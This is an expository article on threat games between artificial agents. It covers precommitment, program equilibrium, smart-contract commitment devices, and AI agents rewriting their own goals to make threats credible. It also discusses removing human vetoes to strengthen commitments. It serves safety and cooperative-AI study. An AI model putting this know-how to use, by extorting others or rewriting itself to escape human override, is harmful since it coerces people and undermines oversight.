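# Precommitment, self-modification and simulation in threat games between artificial agents

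## Threats, credibility and the advantage of moving first

In a threat game, one agent tries to get something from another, or to stop it from acting, by announcing a harm that will follow if the other does not comply. Economists and strategists have studied such games since the 1950s, with kidnappers, trade unions and nuclear powers as the players. Later work in decision theory and AI safety studies threat games between computer programs. A program may be able to bind itself to a course of action before the situation arises (precommitment), rewrite its own goals or decision rule (self-modification), or run a copy of its opponent to find out what the opponent will do (simulation). Each of these can change who gives way and who suffers the harm. A dispute that began in 2007 involves all three, and concerns whether an agent inside a simulation can defeat the simulator's threat by rewriting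 itself before the threat arrives.

Threat games rely on a small amount of game theory, much of which goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016). Schelling shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics with Robert Aumann, according to Econlib's *Thomas Schelling*.

### Why a bare threat is empty

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used the word "threat" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, where it covers almost any announcement of unpleasant consequences. In his sense, a threatener says that it will do something in some contingency that it would plainly prefer not to do if the contingency came about. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only reporting what he would want to do anyway, which Schelling suggested calling a "warning". If the landowner says he will shoot, he is making a threat. Deterrence is the use of a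 threat to keep someone from acting, but the same reasoning covers threats that demand something, such as the standard example here.

A threatener demands 4 units from a target. The target can comply or refuse. If it refuses, the threatener can do nothing or punish it, in which case the target loses 10 units and the threatener loses 1. Both know all these numbers, and they will never meet again.

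We can solve this game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move and working back to the first. The threatener moves last, after a refusal. Punishing would leave it at −1 and doing nothing would leave it at 0, so it does nothing. The target can foresee this and knows it would lose 4 by paying and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. The threatener can foresee both choices, so it knows from the start that its demand will bring in nothing. Both sides end at 0. A credible threat is one that the other side believes because the threatener would in fact carry it out, so this threat is not credible.

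The result depends on whether the threatener gains or loses by punishing. If punishing brought the threatener a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 1, the announcement would be a warning in Schelling's sense, and the target would believe it and pay. The bare threat fails because the prospect of harm is useful only before the target refuses, and inflicting the harm afterwards gains the threatener nothing.

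If the game is written as a single table in which each side picks a complete plan in advance, it has two Nash equilibria, pairs of plans in which neither side would gain by changing its own plan alone. In one, the target refuses and the threatener would let a refusal pass. In the other, the threatener plans to punish any refusal and the target pays. The threatener has no reason to revise that plan, because the target pays and the punishment is never carried out. Backward induction rules out the second equilibrium by considering what the threatener would do after an actual refusal, when punishing would leave it worse off. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argued that this sort of gap between the two analyses helped to reshape game theory. The one-table form tends to hide questions of timing and information, which were repeatedly central to Schelling's examples,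 and theorists such as Reinhard Selten later developed equilibrium concepts that respect the order of moves.

### What changes when someone is bound

The threatener's problem is that it will be free to choose later, and the target knows it. Suppose it gives up that freedom by making a commitment, which the survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes as an actor's binding itself to a course of action so that going back on it is either impossible or costly. For now we can assume that a program has some device for doing this, since the possible devices are a separate subject.

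If the threatener has bound itself to punish a refusal, and the target knows this before it chooses, the target loses 4 by complying or 10 by refusing. It therefore complies, the threatener gains 4, and the punishment is never carried out.

The target can also commit first. If it has bound itself to refuse, and the threatener knows this before making any commitment of its own, the threatener can gain nothing from a threat and would lose by carrying it out. It therefore makes no threat, and both payoffs stay at 0. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a threat cannot deter someone already committed and can only make the mutual damage certain.

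The bad case occurs when both sides have bound themselves without knowing that the other has done the same. The target must then refuse, and the threatener must punish it. The result is −1 and −10, which neither side would have chosen at any stage.

| Who is bound, and who knows | What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | Target refuses, threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |
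| Threatener first, and the target knows | Target pays | +4 | −4 |
| Target first, and the threatener knows | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Both, each in ignorance of the other | Target refuses, threatener punishes | −1 | −10 |

Real agents are rarely certain that the other side is bound. A target that puts probability *q* on the punishment expects to lose 10*q* by refusing, so it pays once *q* is above 0.4. A threatener that puts probability *p* on a refusal, whatever the reason, expects 4(1 − *p*) − *p* from binding itself, which is positive until *p* reaches 0.8. So the target needs to be believed with twice the probability that the threatener does. This gap depends on these particular numbers and arises because the threatener loses little by punishing, but a sensible extortionist can be expected to choose punishments of that kind.

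A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. In the 1950s the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had characterised threats by the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me", a criterion Schelling rejected. Raising the threatener's loss from punishing from 1 to 50 leaves the second row of the table unchanged, because a target that knows the threatener is bound still compares 4 with 10, and still pays. But the larger loss limits the risk the threatener can take. With a loss of 50, it can profitably bind itself only if the chance of a refusal is below about 7 per cent. Schelling conceded this point when he allowed for mistakes and irrational moves, which he said took him some way back towards the "hurt-more" view.

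He also noticed that an agent can make a less than absolute commitment by attaching a penalty to its own backing down. The penalty must be large enough to make backing down the worse option. In the example, the threatener needs a penalty above 1 to make it prefer punishing a refusal to letting it go. The target needs a penalty above 6 to hold it to its refusal, because paying a bound threatener would otherwise leave it 6 better off than refusing. If the only penalties available are between 1 and 6, only the threatener can bind itself.

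A second asymmetry is in when each side must make its commitment known. A commitment to refuse helps the target only by preventing threats, so the threatener must learn of it before making one. If the threatener doesn't know of the commitment and makes no threat, the target gets 0, as it would have anyway. If a threat does come, the bound target loses 10 when it could have lost 4. The threatener has an easier task because it can deliver proof of its own commitment together with the demand.

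### Chicken, and the use of weakness

The best-known model of such a contest is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other down the middle of a road. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and the other wins; if neither swerves, they crash. Common illustrative payoffs are 0 each if both swerve, −1 for the driver who swerves and +1 for the other if only one does, and −1000 each for the crash. In each of the two stable outcomes, one driver swerves and the other keeps straight, and the payoffs don't favour either one. In a third equilibrium, each driver independently keeps straight with probability 1/1000.

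Myerson analysed a closely related game in which two people each choose whether to claim an asset worth *V* or defer. If both claim, they fight and each loses *c*. If everyone expects the first to claim and the second to defer, sensible players will do so, and the first in effect owns the asset. Without any such shared expectation, the symmetric equilibrium has each of them claiming with probability *V*/(*V* + *c*). With *V* = 99 and *c* = 1, they fight about 98% of the time, and each has an expected gain of zero.

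A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window does not need to rely on expectations, because he can no longer swerve and the other driver can see this. The other driver must now choose between losing face and dying. Schelling drew the general lesson that in bargaining "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reading reviews of the founding treatise of game theory rather than the treatise itself.

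His own first illustration was a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it, but the buyer would like to pay $16,000. Insisting on that price will not help him, because both know he would pay more rather than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. By making higher prices worse for himself, he has left the seller to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

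Schelling described what the buyer has done using a term from accident law, the "last clear chance". Each party to a collision has a last point at which it could have prevented the accident, and the party whose point comes later has the last clear chance. A commitment leaves that chance with the other side. This is also why it can help to be stubborn or out of reach, and why, in Schelling's words, madmen and small children "can often not be controlled by threats". But the stubbornness has to be apparent before the threatener commits itself. Schelling remarked that being out of town does no good if the threat is already binding when the messenger arrives.

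### Threats and promises

Throwing away the steering wheel is an unconditional commitment, which is enough in Chicken but not in extortion. If an extortionist bound itself to punish the target whatever happened, the target would lose 10 by refusing and 14 by paying, so it would refuse and keep its 4 units. The extortionist therefore has to commit to a rule under which it punishes the target if and only if the target refuses. Schelling distinguished the two by saying that an ordinary commitment fixes a course of action, while a threat fixes a course of reaction.

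The second half of that rule is a promise not to punish a target that complies. In the extortion example, the threatener has an incentive to keep this promise, because punishing a target that has paid would lower the threatener's own payoff by 1. In other games the threatener has no such incentive, and the threat fails because the target cannot rely on the promise. One of Schelling's small games illustrates this. Column chooses first, Row responds, and each cell lists Row's payoff and then Column's.

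| | Column chooses I | Column chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| Row answers i | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Row answers ii | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Without a commitment, Row would answer I with i and II with ii, so Column chooses I and gets 5, while Row gets 2. If Row only threatens to answer I with ii, Column would get 1 from choosing I but still 0 from choosing II, so it still chooses I. Row must also promise to answer II with i, even though it would do better at that point by playing ii. With both the threat and the promise in force, Column chooses II and each side gets 4.

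Schelling found it hard to draw an exact line between threats and promises, and ended by treating them as two aspects of one conditional commitment. The most useful mark of a promise is that the other party can enforce it or release the promiser from it. In the 1956 essay he pointed out that a corporation's "right" to be sued, which seems an odd privilege, is the power to make promises that people will believe. A kidnapper may want to release his victim, who would gladly promise not to inform on him but has no way to make the promise binding. Promises also differ from threats in that the promiser has to follow through when the promise works, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out.

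### What it means to move first

Schelling wrote that the power to commit oneself in such a game is equivalent to having the first move. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a game where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then gives its best response. To move first in this sense, the leader must have fixed its choice by the time the follower chooses, and the follower must know what that choice is.

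Committing first helps only if the other side learns of the commitment before it acts. Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Face to face, the first person to name a price with those words wins. Suppose instead that the parties bargain by letter, and each letter is binding once signed. The buyer signs at $16,000 on Monday. The seller, who has not yet received the letter, signs at $19,000 on Tuesday. The buyer gains nothing by committing a day earlier, because the seller did not know, and there is no sale. The same problem occurs in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, where the Soviet side builds a machine that will destroy the world in response to an attack and plans to announce it a few days later, but the attack comes before the announcement.

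The target can also be the first mover even though it acts last. This happens if the threatener can work out today what the target will do next week, because the target's choice is then already fixed and known. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) describes a player that gives up some payoff to simulate its opponent as being in much the same position as one that gives up some payoff to let the opponent commit.

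### Why software is different

People find it hard to bind themselves, and harder to prove that they have done so. Schelling thought it remarkable that there was no simple, universal way to make such commitments. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, notes that humans can partly read one another's intentions from voice and facial expression, and otherwise rely on costly devices such as contracts, treaties and audits. Programs that can read each other's source code could be fully transparent to one another.

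Four properties of software matter for threats. Another agent can inspect a program, copy it, and run the copy in advance to see what it does, and the program's owner or the program itself can rewrite it. Kovařík and colleagues start from the first three. Because an AI agent's behaviour follows from its code, others can in certain cases predict it reliably by reasoning about the code or running a copy in a simulation. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss the fourth. Schelling had seen that it can help to bargain through an agent whose incentives differ from one's own. The choice of incentives is narrow with human agents, but the designer of an artificial agent can in principle choose them freely. An artificial agent might also change its own preferences during a game, because the changed agent would satisfy the old preferences better than the unchanged agent could.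 Hadfield and Koh see a danger that everyone will try to make their agents tougher than the rest and destroy the bargaining surplus.

Much of this literature is hopeful, since agents that can show each other their code can cooperate where people would defect. But an extortionist can use the same transparency to prove that it is committed to carrying out its threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". If committing first is an advantage, every agent also has a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose purely by expected consequences will want to commit as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results.

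All this assumes that a reader can learn from an agent's code how it will act. Hadfield and Koh stress that the agents now in use are built on neural networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, whose goals are opaque even to their makers. Someone with a full copy of such a system could not tell by inspecting it whether it would punish a refusal. Running the copy looks more promising, but Kovařík and colleagues point out that an agent with access to a source of randomness may still be unpredictable. Self-modification also has a drawback, because an agent that can write a commitment into its own code may be able to delete it.

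With the same payoffs, the target in the extortion example may pay 4, lose 10 or receive no demand, depending on which agent has bound itself, which did so first, and whether the other knows.

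## Commitment devices and what they need in order to work

In the extortion example, a threatener that has bound itself to punish a refusal collects 4 units from its target. That result assumed the binding. As Huck and Müller (1998) recall in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Schelling held that a commitment helps the agent that makes it only if it is irreversible and news of it reliably reaches the other side. The news must also arrive before the other side chooses.

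### Binding, proof and timing

Software can fail to meet any of these requirements. A program that punishes refusals may also contain a routine that lets its owner cancel the punishment. The file a threatener shows may differ from the one it is running. And if a proof takes an hour to check and the target has a minute to answer, the target will answer without checking it.

Let *a* be the target's probability that the device is real, meaning that a refusal would bring the punishment. As with any uncertain punishment in this example, the target pays only if 10*a* > 4, that is, if *a* > 0.4.

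That threshold is easy to meet when the target has only one doubt, but several doubts together can bring *a* below it. Suppose the target is unsure whether the code on display is the code in use, whether the threatener is unable to change it, and whether the program will detect a refusal and be able to act on it. If the target gives each condition an independent probability of 0.75, *a* is about 0.42 and it pays. At 0.7 each, *a* is about 0.34 and it refuses. The threatener can still profit from a device the target doubts by demanding less, because the target will pay any sum below 10*a*. When *a* is 0.34, the target will pay 3 units but not 4.

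A target that wants to deter the threat with its own refusal device must meet a higher standard. The threatener gains by binding itself as long as the probability of refusal is below 0.8. If an unbound target would pay, deterrence therefore requires the threatener to believe, with a probability above 0.8, that the target's device binds it to refuse. If that belief depends on three independent conditions, the threatener must give each a probability of about 0.93.

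Sham devices make the threatener's problem worse. A sham that the target believes earns the same 4 units as a real device, and its owner loses nothing if the target refuses. So if targets could not tell the two apart, every threatener would prefer a sham, and targets would have no reason to pay. Inspection has to be good enough to prevent this. If one threatener in ten has a real device and the other nine display shams, a target should pay a threatener that passes its test only if the test exposes more than five in six shams.

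The device does not have to make punishment certain. If a threatener commits to punishing a random half of refusals, the target still expects to lose 5 by refusing, so it pays. The threatener's own expected loss from a refusal falls from 1 to 0.5. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) showed in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that a leader who commits to a randomised plan of this kind does at least as well as it could in any equilibrium of the game where both sides choose at once. But it takes less doubt to make a randomised threat fail. If *a* is 0.75, a target facing a threat to punish half of all refusals expects to lose only 3.75 by refusing, so it refuses.

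### When the other side sees the commitment imperfectly

The calculations so far take the target's belief *a* as given, but in equilibrium that belief has to match what threateners actually do. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that, as a result, the first mover loses its advantage if the other side sees the first move with even slight noise.

Turocy (2016) works through Bagwell's example in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. A leader can be aggressive or moderate, and a follower can yield or stand firm. Each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

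| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader is moderate | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both choose at once, the leader does better by being moderate whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so it stands firm and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader can be aggressive. The follower then yields, because yielding gives it 2 and standing firm gives it 1, and the leader gets 5.

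Now suppose the follower sees only a report of the leader's move, which is correct 99 times in 100. A follower who is sure the leader was aggressive will treat a report of moderation as a mistake and yield anyway. But if the follower always yields, the leader does better to be moderate and collect 6, so aggression followed by yielding is no longer an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomising) is for the leader to be moderate and the follower to stand firm regardless of the report, so the leader gains nothing by moving first.

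Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on excluding equilibria where the players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has such an equilibrium close to the original first-mover outcome. In the example, the leader is aggressive with probability 0.99. The follower always yields after a report of aggression and yields about 49 per cent of the time after a report of moderation.

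This is an equilibrium because a report of moderation is now equally likely to come from an aggressive leader and a faulty report (0.99 × 0.01) or from a moderate leader and a correct report (0.01 × 0.99). The follower therefore expects 2.5 whether it yields or stands firm, so it is willing to randomise. The leader expects about 4.99 from either move, almost the full 5. The equilibrium exists as long as the report is correct at least three-quarters of the time.

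The noisy game has a third equilibrium, in which the leader is aggressive only 1 per cent of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens argued that a theory of how players select among equilibria would pick the one close to the first-mover outcome. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996), Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger found that in games with more players, a little noise can destroy particular pure equilibria, but at least one noise-free outcome approximately survives unless the payoffs are specially arranged.

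Huck and Müller tested the dispute on economics students in Berlin. Three groups of 40 played a similar game, with reports that were always correct, wrong 1 per cent of the time, or wrong 10 per cent of the time. Each student played five rounds against changing opponents. Bagwell's result predicts that leaders in the noisy groups will stop trying to lead. In the last round, 19 of the 20 leaders in the 1 per cent group chose the aggressive move, as did 14 of 20 in the 10 per cent group, up from fewer at the start. The group without noise also had 14, and Huck and Müller thought its players had become bored. The numbers are small and the players were human, but the first-mover advantage survived some noise.

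The extortion example is similar. If binding doesn't reduce the threatener's payoff, the original equilibrium survives noise, because a threatener that expects payment has no reason not to bind itself. If binding reduces its payoff by 0.1, the pure equilibrium no longer exists. A target that is certain the threatener is bound will pay regardless of the report it sees, so the threatener can gain 0.1 by not binding. When reports are wrong 1 per cent of the time, there is again a randomised equilibrium close to the original outcome. The threatener binds itself about 98.5 per cent of the time, and the target pays about 97 per cent of the time even when it sees no device. The threatener's expected payoff is still about 3.9.

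Inspecting a commitment device can also take a lot of effort, especially if the device is a large program. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the follower must give up a small part of its payoff to observe the leader's move, the players end up with the same payoffs as if the follower could not observe at all. A follower who can predict the move won't give up anything to see it, and the leader then has no reason to commit because the follower isn't watching. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational.

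A target should not count on this fragility, though. If inspecting and binding each reduce a player's payoff by 0.1 in the extortion example, there is an equilibrium where the threatener never binds and the target refuses without inspecting. In another equilibrium, the threatener binds 97.5 per cent of the time, and the target inspects one demand in forty and pays the rest without inspection. These rare inspections are enough to make binding worthwhile, and the threatener's expected payoff is again 3.9.

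### Commitments that depend on other commitments

An agent's program can read the other agent's program as well as watch its behaviour, so its commitments can depend on what the other agent has committed to. This creates a new problem, because two such commitments may be impossible to keep together. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each would have to be $50 below the other.

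The same trouble arises in the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both commit to matching the other's action, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy their commitments. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome satisfies both commitments.

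Kalai and colleagues avoid the circle by letting each commitment depend on the other side's device, not on the action it produces. In the shop example, "we will meet any posted price" refers to the number printed in the other advertisement. Anyone who reads both advertisements can work out one price for each shop.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, had found a version of this idea suited to software. A program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare. In his game, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program, and its output determines what the player does. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

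Tennenholtz proposed that both players in a prisoner's dilemma submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both submit it, both cooperate. A player who submits anything else faces defection and can do no better than defect too, which is worse for that player than mutual cooperation. Both players therefore keep the program, even though they meet only once and no court enforces an agreement.

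A program with an extra blank line or a renamed variable would behave identically but fail the text comparison. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) calls the equilibrium fragile for this reason. Two designers who have never spoken are unlikely to write the same text. In later work, the programs run each other instead of comparing texts.

Such devices can sustain many outcomes besides cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues describes the full set for two-player games. It is named after the folk theorem for repeated games, which yields the same set of payoffs.

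An outcome belongs to the set if it is feasible and individually rational. It is feasible if some lottery over the possible combinations of actions would produce it on average. It is individually rational if each player gets at least its minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to when it plays its best response. The theorem states that for any finite two-player game, there is a single collection of commitment devices whose equilibria produce every outcome in the set.

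The proof builds such a collection. Each player's device has three parts: the lottery the player proposes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two lotteries are the same, the devices add their numbers, drop any whole part, and use the remainder to draw the result. Otherwise, each device plays its fallback.

In equilibrium, both players propose the same lottery and pick their numbers uniformly at random. Neither can bias the draw, because adding a fixed number to a uniformly random one and keeping only the fractional part of the sum gives a uniformly random result. Each player also chooses a fallback that holds the other to its minmax payoff. A player that proposes a different lottery therefore gets at most its minmax payoff, which is no better than the agreed outcome.

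The joint draw matters in games where only one player at a time can get the high payoff. Kalai and colleagues describe one where two players can fight or relinquish. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. A shared lottery over who fights gives each an average of 5. If the players randomise independently, the best equal result is an average of 3⅛ each, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. Tennenholtz's theorem covered only independent randomising, so it applied to fewer outcomes.

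### What the theorem allows an extortionist

An outcome of a threat game can be "individually rational" and still leave a player worse off than if they had not taken part. The extortion example shows this when each side chooses an action without seeing the other's. Each cell lists the threatener's payoff and then the target's.

| | Threatener holds back | Threatener punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Target pays | +4, −4 | +3, −14 |
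| Target refuses | 0, 0 | −1, −10 |

The target can limit the threatener to 0 by refusing, because the threatener's best reply is not to punish. The threatener can limit the target to −10 by punishing, because the target's best reply is to refuse. So the theorem covers every feasible outcome that gives the threatener at least 0 and the target at least −10, including the one in which the target pays the 4 units and is not punished.

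Two devices are enough to sustain extortion. The threatener's device holds back if the target has submitted one particular paying device, and punishes otherwise. The target's device pays if the threatener's device is as described, and refuses otherwise. The target would therefore lose at least 10 by submitting any other device, and the threatener would get at most 0. Neither gains by changing, so extortion is an equilibrium, with the same structure as Tennenholtz's cooperation.

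The theorem also covers harsher outcomes. Suppose the devices are set so that the target pays and is then still punished half the time, as decided by a joint lottery. The target loses 9 on average and the threatener gains 3.5. This is also an equilibrium, because a target that backs out loses 10, although the threatener has no reason to prefer it to simple payment.

In another equilibrium, the target submits a program that always refuses and the threatener submits one that never punishes. Both get 0, and neither can do better by changing only its own program. Cooperation and extortion are therefore both equilibria of the same game with the same devices. Extortion is possible because the threatener can do harm. If the threatener could not punish, the target could always secure 0 by refusing, and the theorem would allow no outcome that gives the target less.

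Kalai and colleagues require their devices to be voluntary. Every player can decline to commit and play the original game instead, and the response of the other side's device cannot depend on which action such a player has picked. This keeps the target's choice private but doesn't protect the target from harm, because the threatener's device can treat every uncommitted target as one that has refused, and punish it. A target that stays out of the commitment game then loses 10.

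The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that players need a good deal of coordination because there are so many equilibria, and suggest that ordinary talk beforehand would help them settle on a contract. In a threat game, that talk would include the demand itself. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that it may be better to offer a narrower set of devices that supports only efficient or fair outcomes. Someone would have to build that set and prevent players from using other devices, which is hard if agents can write their own programs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, extends the approach to players with private information, whose devices can disclose it on condition that the other side's device does the same.

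### Smart contracts

The devices in these theorems are mathematical objects, but blockchains already provide something similar. A blockchain is a public ledger maintained by many computers, and a smart contract is a program stored on it. Anyone can read the contract, and the network runs it as written. The contract can hold money, so an agent can bind itself by putting down a deposit that it forfeits if it backs down. In the extortion example, the deposit must be more than 1 unit for the threatener and more than 6 for the target.

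*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models games where players can deploy such contracts before they act. With one contract, the game has the Stackelberg outcome. With two, it becomes a "reverse Stackelberg" game, where the leader commits to a rule for responding to what the follower does. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) writes C¹(C²(*G*)) for the version of a game *G* where player 1 deploys a contract first and player 2 deploys one afterwards. Player 1's contract can remove some of player 1's own options depending on which contract player 2 has deployed.

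In the extortion example, whoever deploys a contract first is therefore the first mover. That contract can be written to stay in force whatever the other side deploys later, so the target pays if the threatener's contract came first and faces no threat if the target's contract came first. The ledger largely solves the problems of proof and timing, because everyone can see the contracts and their order.

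Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) studied this as a security problem in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*. A designer may show that a game on a blockchain has a good equilibrium while assuming that the players cannot commit. A player who deploys a side contract can then take the leader's position and change the result. They extended the analysis in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*. A game is "Stackelberg resilient" if adding commitments of this kind leaves its equilibria unchanged. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* gives a small example of a game that is not resilient, in which one of several popsicle vendors creates a new equilibrium by deploying a contract.

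Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach proved that computing the best contract is infeasible in general. This gives a target little protection in a simple case like the example, where the extortionist's best contract fits in one sentence.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how such devices work under real incentives. Block producers decide the order in which the network records contracts and transactions. They can see what others have submitted, simulate the results, and insert their own transactions just before or just after. What they can gain this way is usually called maximal extractable value, the "MEV" of the paper on popsicle vendors. The operator of a commitment device may therefore take the first mover's advantage from the agents that use it.

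Sun and colleagues expect AI agents to compete for the same position. One method they describe is flooding the network so that the mediator never sees the other agents' commitments. This would seriously endanger a target that relies on announcing its refusal early. If its contract reaches the ledger only after the threatener's, both sides are bound and the target loses 10. Sun and colleagues also cite experiments in which the agent proposing a contract learned to keep almost all the gains from cooperation.

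A contract also depends on accurate inputs. The network can guarantee that the program runs, but it cannot verify whether a kidnapper has released a hostage or an extortionist has damaged a server. Sun and colleagues give the example of two cars that have committed to obey a shared signal at a junction. A car that misreads "caution" as "fast" does better than one that reads the signal correctly, even though its program may not have changed. A threatener that has lodged a deposit could likewise keep it by feeding the contract false evidence that it had punished a refusal. If the target foresees this, the deposit adds little to *a*.

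### Proving what an AI agent will do

An AI agent might try to act as its own commitment device by proving that it is running a particular model. Sun and colleagues describe two ways of assuring others that a commitment will hold once it is in force. One is a cryptographic proof that a computer has carried out a given computation correctly, which others can check without repeating the computation. The methods of 2022 and 2023 could handle neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and made them 10 to 20 times slower. The other is to monitor the agent and penalise it if it breaks the commitment. Most working systems used monitoring, which takes less computation but fails when a single breach earns more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention a loss of $20 million from an exploit of this kind.

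Even a perfect proof of computation would show only that a certain network produced a certain output. Because the network is opaque, other agents still could not tell what it will do later if its target refuses. An agent may also be unwilling to reveal its parameters, for privacy or commercial reasons. It would then have to rely on an intermediary to vouch for them, and Sun and colleagues point out that the intermediary could take bribes to misreport them.

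An extortionist can avoid much of this difficulty by putting a few lines of ordinary code, rather than its own network, in charge of the punishment and giving up its access to that code. The target then needs to understand only the code and what blocks access to it, however opaque the extortionist is. A target can commit to refusing in the same way, but only if it can hand over control of the payment. That may be easy for money in an account and much harder for a concession that the target must carry out itself over several months.

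### Commitments that nobody can call off

The ability to make credible commitments has good uses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of an AI system that commits to erasing private information after using it, which a person cannot reliably do. The survey also lists ways this ability could help extortionists. Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, would work better if the attacker could credibly promise to restore the data. AI-controlled weapons could make coercion more frequent by letting their owners back complicated demands with credible threats.

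A commitment can also harm the agent that makes it. If an agent commits to a fixed cooperative course, others can adapt and exploit it. If it commits to a punishment, a false alarm may trigger the punishment. The survey's main historical case is Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", a system the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The automation made the threat of retaliation more credible, but it also left little chance to stop a launch once the system had triggered.

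The survey recommends keeping humans in the loop where the stakes are high, but a human veto weakens the owner's commitment, so owners who want to be believed have an incentive to remove the veto. A veto also does not always remove the threat. In the extortion example, if the operator would block half of all punishments, *a* is 0.5 and the target still pays. The veto protects the target only if the target expects the operator to use it at least 60 per cent of the time.

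Having a human present doesn't guarantee that they will step in, either. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it and did not.

Other proposals in the survey aim to build trust without giving agents stronger ways to bind themselves. Unique identifiers, for example, would let AI agents build reputations, as sellers do in online markets. An extortionist could also build a reputation for carrying out its threats. But it would have to bear the losses from punishing its targets each time and avoid being punished itself, whereas a commitment device that works may never have to be used.

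## Rewriting oneself to make or resist threats

A deposit or a smart contract does not change an agent's preferences. The threatener in the extortion example would still rather not lose 1 unit by punishing a refusal, and it punishes only because the device has removed or penalised the option of doing nothing. An agent that can modify itself could change its preferences instead. If the threatener rewrites its goals so that leaving a refusal unpunished counts as a loss of 2, then after a refusal it can punish and end at −1 or do nothing and end at −2, so it punishes. A target that knows about the rewrite can predict this, so it pays the 4 units.

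Once an agent has rewritten itself to want to carry out what it announces, the announcement is a warning in Schelling's terms, not a threat. No third party has to hold a deposit or enforce a contract. The rewritten agent also has no wish to escape its commitment, whereas an agent bound by an external device will escape if it can.

A defender can make a threat credible by handing control of the punishment to people known to be eager to punish, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) added another option, which is to hand control to the defender's own future self, altered so that it is willing to retaliate. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether a rational agent can alter itself in this way, and whether the punishment that follows would be rational too.

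### Intending what it would be irrational to do

Kavka's main example is a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate. It fears that its rival would discover a bluff through leaks or spies. But it knows that retaliating after an attack would kill many millions of innocent people, so it would then have conclusive moral reasons to hold back.

Kavka argued that the nation ought to form the intention anyway. People usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, but this intention also influences the rival, and if it deters the rival, the act never happens. He then argued that a rational and morally good agent cannot form it. Rationally intending an act means being disposed to do it because of the reasons one sees for it, and this agent sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. The agent could force itself to make a pledge, but even if that produced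 a disposition to retaliate, the disposition would conflict with the agent's own view of the reasons.

The same difficulty arises without morality. In the extortion example, the threatener's only reason not to punish is that it would lose 1 unit. Kavka traced the difficulty to the fact that a deliberate intention is the end of one act, forming the intention, and the start of another, carrying it out. We can judge the intention by either act. The two judgements usually agree, but in deterrence they can conflict.

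An agent in this position can still start a process that will change its values, such as a programme of re-education. Kavka described this as treating oneself as an object to be moulded. He considered the objection that people would probably fail and would do better to bluff, and replied that they could attempt the change and bluff as well. The change should be easier for a program that can rewrite its own goals than for a person, but bluffing will be harder if others can read the program's code.

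### Does a useful plan make the later act rational?

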